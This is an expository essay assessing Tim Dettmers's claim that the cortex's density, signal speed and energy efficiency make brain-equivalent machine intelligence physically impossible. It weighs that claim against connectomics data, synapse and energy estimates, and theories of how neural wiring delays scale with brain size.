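# The speed and density of the neocortex as a limit on machine intelligence, and the physical feasibility of brain-scale computing

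## The argument from the cortex and the terms it uses

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans it is only two to four millimetres thick and has a volume of about half a litre, yet it carries out most of the processing for perception, planning and language. The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, and signals cross it in tens of milliseconds.

Some researchers think that no machine can match the cortex. They argue that silicon with the same capacity would have to fill far more space, and that the distances, data traffic and heat in a machine that large would cancel out whatever it gained from its extra parts. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers has made this argument most explicitly. The dispute draws on neuroscience, chip engineering and physics, and a fair amount of it comes from people using the same word for different things.

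### Neurons and chips

A neuron is a nerve cell. Its short branches, the dendrites, collect signals from other cells, and a longer fibre, the axon, carries its own signal away. That signal is the spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and has nearly the same size and shape whatever triggered it. The junction where an axon meets another cell is a synapse. A spike arriving there releases chemicals that cross a tiny gap and make the receiving cell slightly more or less likely to fire a spike of its own. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with learning. Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, writes that a typical neuron of the cerebrum, the part of the brain that includes the cortex, has 5,000 to 15,000 synapses. He compares the strength of a synapse to a weight in an artificial neural network, one of the adjustable numbers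 by which the network multiplies its inputs.

The usual measure of a computer's arithmetic speed is floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. An accelerator is a chip that does a large number of these operations at once, which running neural networks requires. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU.

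Latency is the time between sending a signal and its arrival. Bandwidth is the amount of data that a link or a memory can move per second. A lorry full of hard disks has high bandwidth but also high latency. Bandwidth also differs from capacity, and a contributor to *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, gave figures that show the difference. The A100, then a leading accelerator, could read its 40 gigabytes of memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, or all of it 40 times per second. A buyer could get almost 9,000 times as much storage in solid-state drives for $40,000, but the entire array would deliver only 1 to 2 terabytes per second, so reading it through once would take three to six minutes.

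Density is the number of computing or memory elements in a given volume. Dettmers usually means *compute* density, the number of operations per second in a given volume. A few very fast elements can have the same compute density as many slow ones, and much of what follows depends on this trade-off between speed and number.

### Von Neumann's comparison

People began comparing neurons with electronic components almost as soon as there were electronic computers. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design some of the first computers, planned to lecture on the subject at Yale in the spring of 1956, but illness prevented him. According to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, his unfinished manuscript was published in May 1958, after his death.

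In *The Computer and the Brain*, von Neumann (1958) took the brain to have a volume of about a litre, a power consumption of about 10 watts and about 10^10 neurons. That comes to 10^-7 cubic centimetres and 10^-9 watts per neuron. A transistor of the day, including the space around it, took up 10 to 100 cubic centimetres and used perhaps a tenth of a watt. Neurons therefore took up less space and used less energy than transistors, in each case by a factor of 10^8 to 10^9.

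Electronic components were faster than neurons. A signal crosses a synapse in a few ten-thousandths of a second, but von Neumann thought recovery time was a better measure, because a neuron that has just fired needs about 15 thousandths of a second before it can respond normally again. Vacuum tubes and transistors reacted and recovered in between a millionth and a ten-millionth of a second, which made them 10^4 to 10^5 times faster. Von Neumann divided the neurons' advantage in size and power use by this advantage in speed, and concluded that nerve tissue could perform about 10^4 times as many elementary actions per second as electronics of the same volume or power. The neurophysiologist W. S. McCulloch similarly described nerve cells as about a thousandth as fast as vacuum tubes, but far smaller and needing far less power.

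Von Neumann did not put much trust in his single figure. Large numbers of slow parts suit work that can be done in parallel, and he expected brains to work that way and computers to work more nearly one step at a time. But parallel and serial work can't be freely converted into each other. Some steps need the results of earlier ones, so adding parts doesn't speed them up. Converting parallel work to serial takes more memory, because the machine has to store intermediate results.

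This comparison set neurons against the electronic parts of the 1950s, and a chip now holds tens of billions of transistors in the space that von Neumann allowed for one. It also treated a neuron and a transistor as equal units, each performing one elementary action at a time. Dettmers would reject this, because he thinks the branches of a neuron do so much processing of their own that a single cell is more like a small neural network. If he is right, the comparison has to be between amounts of computation rather than numbers of parts.

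### Dettmers's argument

In August 2020, Dettmers replied to the LessWrong thread about when readers expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). He was then a doctoral student at the University of Washington and a visiting researcher at Facebook AI Research. He had worked on splitting the training of neural networks across many chips, so he knew first-hand how poorly this can work. By AGI he meant a system that responds to problems as a competent human would and makes no "silly" mistakes. He believed this was "physically impossible with classical computers", meaning non-quantum computers.

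He started from the premise that intelligence is a matter of computing capacity. Food supply limits the intelligence of mammals, he wrote, and something similar holds for AI. He then listed the limits that chips would soon reach. Nobody can build structures smaller than atoms. A given area can shed only so much heat. Finer patterns have more manufacturing defects. Light travels only so far in a second, and the speed of SRAM, the fast memory on the chip, does not keep pace with its size. He expected the industry to reach all of these limits within a couple of years, with perhaps a hundredfold improvement still to come.

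He considered using more chips, but objected that "the speed of light is fixed and networking scales abysmally". Beyond some size, a cluster of chips loses processing power as it grows, because the chips spend their time waiting for each other's data. He reported that even with the networks of 2020, doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time. He allowed for another ten- to hundredfold gain from networks that use only some of their parts for any one input, and a large boost from chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, but neither would be enough.

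Another reader then asked whether the brain was a quantum computer, since otherwise it seemed to prove that suitable hardware can exist. Dettmers did not think so. He replied that the brain's advantage is a compute density many orders of magnitude beyond any classical computer that people will ever design, while using only about 20 watts. Silicon packed that tightly would overheat, he said, and even if somebody solved the cooling, nobody could manufacture it, because memory chips with just a few extra layers already had such high failure rates that they were barely profitable.

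Dettmers's earlier position was "probably not this century", which is much weaker than "physically impossible". In 2015 he estimated the brain's computation at about 10^21 FLOP/s and concluded that supercomputers might reach it by 2037 on the most generous trend, though he thought some time after 2080 was more realistic. In 2020 he wrote that his opinion had not changed.

Put in order, the argument has four steps:

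1. The cortex does a vast amount of computation in a small volume at low power.
2. Human-level intelligence needs about that much computation, linked about that tightly.
3. A machine of equal capacity must be much larger and use much more power.
4. In the larger machine, distance, data traffic and heat consume the gain from the extra parts.

The conclusion depends on all of them. Even if the cortex is as dense as Dettmers thinks and an equal machine would fill a warehouse, we could conclude nothing about what that machine can do unless size itself limits it.

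Different evidence bears on each step. Anatomists can count the cortex's cells and synapses, and physiologists can measure its energy use and the timing of its signals. Converting those counts into operations per second requires a theory of what a synapse and a dendrite compute, and estimates diverge at this point. Whether intelligence needs that much computation is much harder to test directly. Comparisons between species, whose brains differ in size and wiring, provide a little evidence, as does the success or failure of AI systems at human tasks with less computation. Estimates of the size and power use of an equivalent machine can draw on physics and on engineers' attempts to build or simulate networks of that scale. Researchers can test the claim that growth is self-defeating by calculating from the speed of signals and the time and energy needed to move data, and by observing what happens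 when companies connect more chips.

### Two meanings of "slower"

A larger machine might be slower than a cortex because its components are slower or because signals take longer to cross it. The argument depends on the second reason, because electronic components were already ten thousand times faster than neurons in von Neumann's day and have become much faster since.

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Dettmers points out that among the small memories on a processor, the larger ones respond more slowly than the smallest, even though they use the same technology, because they lie further from the circuits that do the arithmetic. But this compares one piece of silicon with another. All of these memories respond in well under a millionth of a second, and a synapse takes hundreds of times longer. Similarly, the GPUs that doubled the training time made a cluster slower than a smaller cluster,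 but this doesn't show how either would compare with a brain.

The word "slower" therefore needs a point of comparison. A machine can get slower as it grows and still have much shorter delays than the brain. One reply in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* gave the extreme example of an imaginary computer the size of the moon. However, a machine can also stall for lack of bandwidth even when every signal travels as fast as physics permits, so light-speed delay alone does not settle the question.

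### Three things a machine might match

"Matching the brain" can mean three things. The first is copying a brain, which requires reproducing its actual cells and connections in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original does. Nobody knows how much detail is enough. The second is performing as many operations per second as a brain does, whatever the operations are for. The third is doing what people can do, by any method.

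A machine can often match the brain's abilities, match its computation or copy it without doing the other two. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any human with a tiny fraction of the brain's computation and without copying the brain. A supercomputer with as many FLOP/s as the brain but no suitable program would have no significant abilities. In his 2020 comments, Dettmers moves between all three ideas, writing that there is no way to replicate a human brain, that chips will fall far short of human processing capability, and that AGI is impossible. AGI could be possible even if the first two claims are true.

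The gap matters because the brain shows only that its own amount of computation is sufficient for human abilities, given the right organisation. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* therefore treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what a machine needs. An argument that machine intelligence is impossible requires a lower bound, which means a reason why less computation would not be enough.

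Dettmers argued in 2015 that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so evolution should have optimised it more than anything else in the body. Humans, he said, can sustain as many neurons as they have only because cooking gets more calories out of food. He also objected that the hope for better algorithms is unfalsifiable, since finding them would prove it but failing to find them could never disprove it.

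The evolutionary point has some force, but probably not enough. Natural selection acted on brains that grow from living cells, run on what a primate can eat and have a body to keep alive. Even the best of those brains may be a poor guide to the least computation needed for, say, proving theorems. The complaint about falsifiability is odder, because Dettmers's own position is the denial of the hope he criticizes. One working machine that needed less computation would prove the hope right and him wrong.

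Dettmers also considered an analogy he associates with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning: the flight of birds is complicated in every detail, while the flight of an aeroplane is essentially air flowing around a wing. He granted that there is some truth in this and asked where to draw the line between the details that matter and those that do not. People can answer that question by building systems that leave details out and seeing what the systems lose.

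Dettmers made a larger concession in his 2020 comments. He wrote that machines might reach superhuman computing power by exploiting physical dimensions in which brains are limited, and that such an intelligence might be superior to ours in many respects, though he would not call it AGI. He also said he would roughly agree with Ethan Perez, another researcher in the thread, if the definition of AGI allowed stupid mistakes and required only that a system solve problems better than humans on average. Perez gave a 25 per cent chance that scaling up and combining existing techniques would produce AGI, most likely between 2024 and 2037. On Dettmers's view, then, the limits on chips allow a machine that outperforms people on average, but not one that also avoids stupid mistakes. His comments never explain why a shortage of computation would cause those mistakes in particular.

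## What measurements of the cortex show about its density, speed and energy use

The first step of Dettmers's argument rests on measurements of the cortex, and some of these are much firmer than others.

### Working figures

A human neocortex has about 16 billion neurons and about 10^14 synapses, and the whole brain uses about 20 watts.

The number of neurons in the cortex is fairly well established. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives 16.3 billion. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated 19 billion from a surface area of 190,000 square millimetres, a thickness of 2.5 millimetres and a density of 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. His area and thickness give a volume of 475 cubic centimetres, usually quoted as half a litre.

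Synapses are harder to count, because researchers have to extrapolate from tiny samples. Lennie used a density of 700 million per cubic millimetre, which comes to 3.3 × 10^14 for the whole cortex. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) reports only about 145 million per cubic millimetre, or 0.7 × 10^14 over the same volume, from what was then the largest sample of human cortex reconstructed in such detail. The figure of 10^14 falls between the two and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

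The 20-watt figure comes from measurements of how much glucose the brain takes from the blood. Lennie cites a median of 77 milligrams per minute in young adults. Burning glucose releases nearly 16 kilojoules per gram, so that rate equals 20 watts. Other published figures are lower. An anthropologist quoted in National Geographic's *You're a Dim Bulb* estimated about 15 watts for a brain of average size, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses 12. According to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025), the brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses 20 per cent of its energy. Sleep lowers the brain's energy use, but Lennie reports that ordinary changes in mental activity do not affect the total.

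### A cubic millimetre of cortex

Shapson-Coe and colleagues imaged a cubic millimetre of tissue from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Surgeons had removed the tissue to reach the diseased area underneath. The team set the sample in resin, cut it into 5,019 slices about 34 nanometres thick and photographed each one with an electron microscope. Software then aligned the images, followed each cell from slice to slice and marked the synapses. The images took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

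The sample contained 57,180 cells, of which 16,087 were neurons and twice as many were glia, the cells that support neurons and insulate their axons. The software found about 150 million synapses. People who checked a selection of axons by hand found that the software had missed 11 per cent of the excitatory synapses, which make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and 35 per cent of the inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. The team's correction for errors raises the total to 153 million.

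One patient's tissue may not be typical. The team could not rule out that years of epilepsy had subtly changed it, though it looked normal under a light microscope. Its density of neurons was also about a third lower than earlier counts in human temporal cortex. At that density, the whole cortex would have between 7 and 8 billion neurons, about half the accepted number. The estimate from this sample of 0.7 × 10^14 synapses in the whole cortex may therefore be too low, which is a reason to prefer 10^14.

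Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that axons and dendrites, the wiring of the cortex, fill nearly three-quarters of the tissue's volume and cell bodies fill about 9 per cent, not counting the fluid between cells or the insulation around axons. The sample also had about 23 centimetres of blood vessels, so a cubic millimetre of cortex includes its own fuel supply and cooling, which density figures for chips usually leave out.

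*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes a similar reconstruction for the mouse. The consortium mapped a block of 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres, containing more than 200,000 cells, after recording the activity of about 75,000 of the block's neurons while the mouse watched film clips. *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, an announcement from the US National Institutes of Health, reports that the block contained four kilometres of axon and 524 million synapses. Lennie had used the same length of axon for each cubic millimetre of human cortex, along with 400 metres of dendrite.

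The mouse block has nearly four times as many synapses per cubic millimetre as the human sample, and Shapson-Coe and colleagues put the density of neurons in one part of the mouse cortex at almost ten times what they found in the human sample. The density of neurons and synapses therefore doesn't explain why people are more intelligent than mice.

### Bits per synapse and memory chips

To compare synapses with computer memory, we need to know how many different strengths a synapse can have. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol and colleagues, 2015) estimated this from places in the rat hippocampus, a structure important for memory, where one axon made two synapses on the same dendrite. Two such synapses have had the same signals at both ends, so any difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely the cell sets them. The differences were so small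 that the full range of sizes had room for 26 distinguishable steps. Specifying one of 26 steps takes 4.7 bits. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat and colleagues, 2024) used a different statistical method and got 24 steps and 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

Both estimates use synapse size as a measure of strength, and both come from the rat hippocampus, so applying them to the human neocortex is a guess. They are also upper limits on how much a synapse could store.

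At 4.7 bits per synapse, the human sample held about 0.7 billion bits per cubic millimetre. Accelerators keep their data in stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. A twelve-layer stack that Micron introduced in 2024 holds 36 gigabytes in 80 to 90 cubic millimetres, or more than 3 billion bits per cubic millimetre. That is over four times the density of the human sample, and about the same as that of the cortex if Lennie's synapse count is right. About 1,600 of these stacks could store the strengths of 10^14 synapses and would take up about 140 cubic centimetres, less than a third of the volume of the cortex.

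This calculation leaves out that the cortex also stores its wiring and does its computing in the same space. A synapse's position in the tissue determines which cells it connects, while a computer copying an irregular network would have to store that information separately. Naming one neuron out of 16 billion takes 34 bits, so a complete list of connections could be several times larger than the list of strengths, although most connections are local and shorter addresses would usually do. A synapse also applies its strength to the signal where that strength is stored. A memory stack has to send its contents to a processor through about a thousand data lines, and the processor, power supply and cooling all take up more space. Storage density alone is therefore a poor argument that the cortex is superior, and Dettmers's case has to depend on how closely the tissue combines storage with computation.

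### How fast signals travel

The best measurements of signal timing in the living human brain come from people with epilepsy whose surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of the brain to plan an operation. Van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, used recordings from 74 of these patients, aged 4 to 51. They sent a one-millisecond pulse through two neighbouring electrodes ten times and averaged the responses at the other electrodes. The latency was the time from the pulse to the peak of the first negative wave. They estimated the length of the nerve bundle between the stimulated and responding sites from an atlas fitted to each patient's brain scan, then divided it by the latency to get a speed.

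Adults typically had latencies of 20 to 30 milliseconds, which meant speeds of about 3 to 6 metres per second along the long bundles that link distant regions. These speeds were roughly twice those in children aged 6 to 13. Adult speeds reached only 2 to 3 metres per second along the short U-shaped fibres between neighbouring folds.

Spikes must travel faster than the quoted speeds, because the measured times include more than travel. The team timed the peak of the wave, which probably comes from many synapses acting at once on the dendrites of the target region. By then the pulse has triggered spikes, the spikes have travelled along the axons, the synapses have released their chemicals and the receiving cells have built up a response. The electrical disturbance from the pulse also hid the first 9 milliseconds, so the method would have missed any earlier response.

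The short and long connections had similar latencies. Van Blooijs and colleagues suggest that the short fibres have thinner, slower axons. But if much of the delay is the same whatever the distance, short connections will look slow even when their axons are not.

Axon thickness gives a separate estimate of spike speed. In axons with myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up the spike, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter. Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014) used an electron microscope to measure insulated axons in three human brains for *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*. Diameters ranged from 0.16 to 9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), but most of the averages were below 1 micrometre. In the nerves of cats, an axon 10 micrometres across carries spikes at about 50 metres per second. At the same ratio, an axon 0.6 micrometres across would carry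 them at about 3 metres per second, close to the speeds that van Blooijs and colleagues found. The few thick axons are much faster, and other researchers have recorded speeds of up to 27 metres per second in the cortex of monkeys.

Sorrentino, Petkoski and colleagues (2022), in *Whole-Brain Propagation Delays in Multiple Sclerosis*, found a similar spread by recording the brain's magnetic fields from outside the skull and measuring how long bursts of activity took to move between regions. Speeds ranged from about 2 to 60 metres per second. The longest connections were about ten times as long as the shortest, but their delays were much less than ten times as long, probably because longer connections tend to have thicker and better insulated axons. The brain has limited room for thick axons, which is one reason delays still grow with brain size.

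Most connections are local and slow. According to Liewald and colleagues, only about 2 per cent of the white-matter fibres that connect areas within a hemisphere run in the deep bundles, and most of the others join neighbouring areas. Most axons within the grey matter are thin and have no myelin, and spikes travel along such axons at less than 1 metre per second. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* simulates spikes travelling at 0.3 metres per second, with an added delay of 0.5 to 1.4 milliseconds at each synapse. *Decodable Spectral Structure of Input Noise in a Layered Cortical Spiking Network* uses the same speed.

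*Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation* (Piña Novo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows how slowly signals can travel between areas of the cortex. The researchers bred mice whose touch receptors respond to light, flashed a light on the palm and recorded spikes in the touch and movement areas of the cortex. The signal covered the 44 millimetres from the hand to the touch area in about 15 milliseconds, or 3 metres per second. It then took another 10 milliseconds to reach the movement area, less than a millimetre away, at a speed of 0.14 metres per second, about a tenth of walking pace. Based on the figures from the cat simulation, a direct trip of that length would take between 4 and 5 milliseconds. The extra time was probably spent crossing additional synapses or waiting for neurons to receive enough input to fire.

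Signals in metal wires and glass fibres travel tens of millions of times faster than spikes in the cortex's long fibre bundles. Delays in the cortex are still short because most signals travel a few millimetres or less, and even the longest fibres within a hemisphere are only about 15 centimetres long.

### How often neurons fire

Neurons in the cortex are silent most of the time. In mice, Piña Novo and colleagues recorded averages of 1.2 spikes per second in the touch area and 0.6 in the movement area before each flash of light. Cells that responded to the flash then peaked at averages of 83 and 26 spikes per second, respectively, for a few thousandths of a second. Lennie cites recordings from monkeys in which neurons briefly reached 100 spikes per second during a task. The low averages may still be overestimates, because electrodes detect active neurons more easily than silent ones.

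If an axon fires once per second, each of its synapses handles about one signal per second. The memory stack described above can send out its entire contents about 30 times per second. But a synapse can respond within about a millisecond of a spike, and a machine would have to find and fetch the right synaptic strengths in that time. These rates therefore compare total traffic but show very little about delay.

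### Where the 20 watts go

Cells use glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work, and lose more than half of the energy as heat in the process. The brain's 20 watts of glucose therefore provide only about 8 watts of ATP. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) attributes 3.09 of those 8 watts to the grey matter of the cortex and 1.85 to the white matter. Two estimates of the brain's power use can differ simply because one counts glucose and the other counts ATP.

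No instrument can measure how much ATP a spike or a synapse uses inside a working brain, so researchers calculate it. When a neuron receives a signal or fires, sodium ions flow into it, and molecular pumps push them out again, using one ATP molecule for every three ions. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, used measurements from rodent cells to calculate how many ions flow at each stage. They added the ATP used to release and recycle the chemicals at synapses and to keep a resting cell electrically charged. For a neuron firing 4 times per second, the total came to 3.29 billion ATP molecules per second.

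Lennie adapted these figures to human neurons, which have longer branches and more synapses, and estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. To estimate how often neurons can spike, he converted the glucose that the human cortex consumes, about 44 per cent of the brain's total, to ATP. Experiments with a drug that blocks the ion pumps suggested that the pumps use about half of this ATP. After he subtracted the energy needed to keep neurons and glia charged at rest, 13 per cent of the cortex's energy remained for the ion flows caused by spikes. That is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one every six seconds. When he chose extreme values for all the uncertain quantities to make the energy per spike as low as possible, the average rose to 0.94 spikes per second.

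On this budget, if a strong signal means 10 spikes in a fifth of a second, only about one neuron in 312 can send one at any moment, even if all the others are silent. An average of 1.8 spikes per second across the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally gets.

*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* estimates an average of 9.6 spikes per second, 60 times Lennie's figure. The estimates differ mainly because the paper assumes a spike uses about a sixth as much energy and leaves 3.7 watts for spikes, compared with about 0.4 in Lennie's figures. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity* assigns only 3.09 watts to all of the cortex's grey matter, so the higher estimate looks too generous. The firing rates recorded in mice lie between the two, but mouse neurons are smaller and use less energy. Estimating the cortex's computation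 by counting the signals at its synapses requires choosing a firing rate, so the uncertainty in that rate carries over into the result.

Estimates also disagree on how the energy is divided. An updated version of Attwell and Laughlin's budget, still based on 4 spikes per second, gives about 44 per cent to synapses, 16 per cent to spikes and 40 per cent to resting cells and upkeep. The rival budget, based on 9.6 spikes per second, gives 46 per cent to spikes. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that synapses often use 90 per cent or more. Laughlin told Richardson (2019), in *Ask an Expert*, that the exact percentages are difficult to establish.

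William Levy and Victoria Calvert separated the energy a neuron uses to combine its inputs, which they called computation, from the energy it uses to send the result to other cells, which they called communication. The first version of their audit, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), estimated that computation uses 0.2 watts of ATP and communication more than 20 times as much. They published the final version in 2021. Its preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, or 35 times as much.

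The ratio of communication to computation depends heavily on how computation is defined. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had used a narrower definition and assigned 99.998 per cent of a neuron's energy use to communication, which makes the ratio about 50,000. Spikes and synapses are also arguably part of how the cortex computes, in which case 0.1 watts covers only one step of the process. But if the division is even roughly right, the cortex uses most of its signalling energy to move information, even though the distances are tiny. The brain evidently faces the same energy demand that Dettmers expects to defeat large machines.

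Levy and Calvert also compared neurons with the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics requires for handling a bit of information, and found that neurons use about 10^8 times as much. The cortex uses little energy compared with a computer, but running on 20 watts doesn't mean it is close to the greatest efficiency physically possible.

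## Why larger brains have longer delays, and whether that makes them less intelligent

Dettmers's argument depends on size itself being a handicap, and brains are a good place to look for evidence of this because they vary so much in size. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), the science writer Douglas Fox notes that an elephant's brain is five million times as large as a honeybee's and that signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it. If distance cancels out the benefit of extra parts, there should be some sign of it in brains between those two sizes.

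### How wiring limits a network of neurons

Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, worked out how delays grow with the number of neurons. They assumed that evolution favoured brains with many connections and short delays. The two conflict because every connection needs wire, which takes up space and pushes the neurons apart, making all the other wires longer.

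Wen and Chklovskii began with a small network in which every axon passes close enough to every other neuron to form a synapse with it. The average delay is the average axon length divided by the speed of the signal. They assumed that in the thin, uninsulated axons of grey matter, speed rises with the square root of diameter, so an axon must be four times as thick to carry signals twice as fast.

The delay is shortest when the wires are about as thick as a synapse is wide and take up about as much space as the synapses do. If the wires are much thinner, the synapses fill nearly all the space, so thinning the wires further slows the signals without bringing the neurons noticeably closer together. If the wires are much thicker, they fill nearly all the space themselves. Doubling their diameter then doubles the width of the network but makes signals only about 40 per cent faster, so the delay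 gets longer.

At that diameter, the synapses set the size of the network. If *n* neurons each connect to all the others, they have about *n*² synapses. If each synapse has a volume *v*, the network is about (*n*²*v*)^(1/3) wide. Dividing this width by the speed of a signal in a wire of the best diameter gives the delay:

*t* ≈ *n*^(2/3) *v*^(1/6) / *β*

Here *β* is the speed of a signal in a wire one micrometre thick, about 1 metre per second. A brain with ten times as many neurons has a delay about 4.6 times as long.

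Wen and Chklovskii set the longest tolerable delay at about a millisecond, roughly how long a spike lasts. With synapses of a fraction of a cubic micrometre, about 10^4 neurons can all connect to each other within that limit. A cortical column, a small block of densely interconnected cortex, contains roughly that many. If the 10^10 neurons of the human cortex all connected to each other, the delay would be several seconds and the network would be about three metres wide.

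Real brains avoid this by being what network theorists call small-world networks. Most connections are local, but a few long ones mean that a signal can get from any neuron to any other in a small number of steps. To estimate the delay on the long connections, Wen and Chklovskii supposed that each of *N* neurons sends one insulated axon of length *L* and diameter *D* to a distant part of the brain. These axons have a total volume of about *NLD*². Because they span the brain, its volume is also about *L*³, so *L* is about √*N* times *D*. The speed of an insulated axon rises in direct proportion to its diameter, by a factor *B* of about 5 metres per second for each micrometre. Dividing length by speed gives

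*T* ≈ √*N* / *B*

The delay doesn't depend on the diameter of the axons, because doubling the thickness of every long axon doubles the speed of its signals but also doubles the width of the brain. The delay is about 20 milliseconds for 10^10 neurons and about 0.6 milliseconds for the 10^7 neurons of a mouse cortex. If every neuron in the mouse cortex connected to every other, the delay would be 50 milliseconds.

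The human figure is close to the delays surgeons have recorded with electrodes, but this agreement is partly luck. The recorded delays include time spent at synapses, and Wen and Chklovskii left out numerical factors throughout, so their results hold only to an order of magnitude. They also ignored the volume of the local wiring when they calculated the 20 milliseconds. They minimised the average delay, although some connections surely matter more than others. They held the number of connections per neuron fixed because nobody knows how much delay an extra connection is worth to an animal.

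The theory explains some anatomy that it was not designed to explain. Running long axons through the grey matter would push local neurons apart, and thicker local wires could not offset the added delay. Collecting the long axons into bundles of white matter avoids most of this problem. From this, Wen and Chklovskii calculated that the cortex should be about a millimetre thick and that its thickness should grow very slowly with brain size, as it does. The theory fits small brains less well, because it predicts much less border between grey and white matter than there is in the smooth, thin sheet that mice have.

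The most important point for Dettmers's argument is that delays grow with the square root of the number of neurons. A brain with 100 times as many neurons has delays only ten times as long. Even if every neuron had to wait for a signal from the far side of the brain before each step, the larger brain would still complete ten times as many steps per second in total. It would be slower, by a factor of ten, only on work in which each step depends on the last and needs a signal to cross the whole brain.

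### Arguments that the human brain is near its limit

Ringo, Doty and colleagues had already argued in *Time is of the essence* (1994) that delay shapes large brains. They calculated that a signal in an average insulated fibre takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel between the human temporal lobes. They thought a single crossing might be tolerable, but a task that needed several would be far too slow. They therefore suggested that large brains keep all the processing for a detailed, time-critical task in one hemisphere, and that this is why the two halves of the human brain specialise. They expected elephants and whales to show strong specialisation too.

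Ringo and colleagues supported this idea with a simulation of two linked networks, one for each hemisphere. They trained the networks to match patterns with either a short or a long delay between the halves, then cut the link. When the networks had little time to respond, those with the long delay lost less from the cut, so they had apparently relied on the link less. Cipollini and Cottrell (2013), in *Uniquely human developmental timing may drive cerebral lateralization and interhemispheric coupling*, reanalysed the results. The long delay was nine time steps longer than the short one, and shifting one curve by nine steps made it match the other. The delay had postponed cooperation between the halves without otherwise reducing it. They also found that the two halves could coordinate through a shared set of output units, whose connections were always fast.

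Evidence from real brains also counts against the idea. Cipollini and Cottrell point out that small-brained animals also have specialised hemispheres. In people, a larger bundle of fibres between the hemispheres contains more thin, slow fibres but is associated with less specialisation. Delay may contribute to specialisation, but it can't fully explain it.

Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, went further and tried to calculate the best possible size for a brain. They defined intelligence as the amount of memory that a brain can compare with its current input in a given time, and treated each synapse as a unit of memory. With few connections, a signal has to pass through many synapses in turn to reach all the others, at about 2 milliseconds each. With many connections it needs fewer steps, but the wiring makes the brain larger.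 They compared three cases, each with 10^15 synapses and signals travelling at 10 metres per second:

| Connections per unit | Width of brain | Time at synapses | Time to cross | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms | 101 ms |
| 10,000 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| 10^15 (all) | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms | about 10,000 ms |

The middle row is the human brain, which is close to the best compromise. Cochrane and colleagues concluded that humans are within 10 to 20 per cent of the maximum that neurons allow.

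That conclusion is much more precise than the calculation can support. An earlier passage puts the human brain 20 to 30 per cent below the best performance, which would need about twice its present volume. The paper also repeats the myth that people use less than 10 per cent of their mental capacity. More importantly, its estimate that a brain four times as large would be only 25 per cent better comes from thickening the axons of the same neurons, so it doesn't show what adding neurons would do. The gain falls to 15 per cent after allowing for the space taken by extra blood vessels, and at eight times the volume performance gets worse. This is a good argument against thickening axons to increase speed, and Wen and Chklovskii's formula strengthens it by removing the gain altogether.

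Cochrane and colleagues also reached the opposite conclusion to Dettmers about machines. They thought the limits were specific to neurons, and that silicon would overtake the brain because it was still improving.

In Scientific American, Fox asks whether evolution could escape the problem by making neurons smaller. Spikes depend on ion channels, valves in the cell membrane that heat sometimes opens by accident. A thick axon has so many channels that one opening by accident makes no difference. Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres thick, a single channel can set off a spike. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already fire about six accidental spikes per second, and slightly thinner ones would fire more than 100. Since the cortex already uses axons close to this limit, it has little room to pack its wiring more tightly.

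Laughlin nevertheless doubted that brains face a hard limit and expected diminishing returns as they get larger. His view seems to fit these arguments better, since none of them shows that adding neurons makes a brain worse.

### How large brains keep some signals fast

Individual delays can differ greatly from the average. According to *The brain timewise*, signals take from 3 to 300 milliseconds to pass between the human hemispheres, depending on the thickness of the fibre. But the shortest crossing time is less than 5 milliseconds in every mammal, because larger brains have a few very thick axons that make up for the extra distance. Wang, Shultz and colleagues (2008), in *Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling*, found the same pattern from shrews to whales, with the fastest axons crossing the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds.

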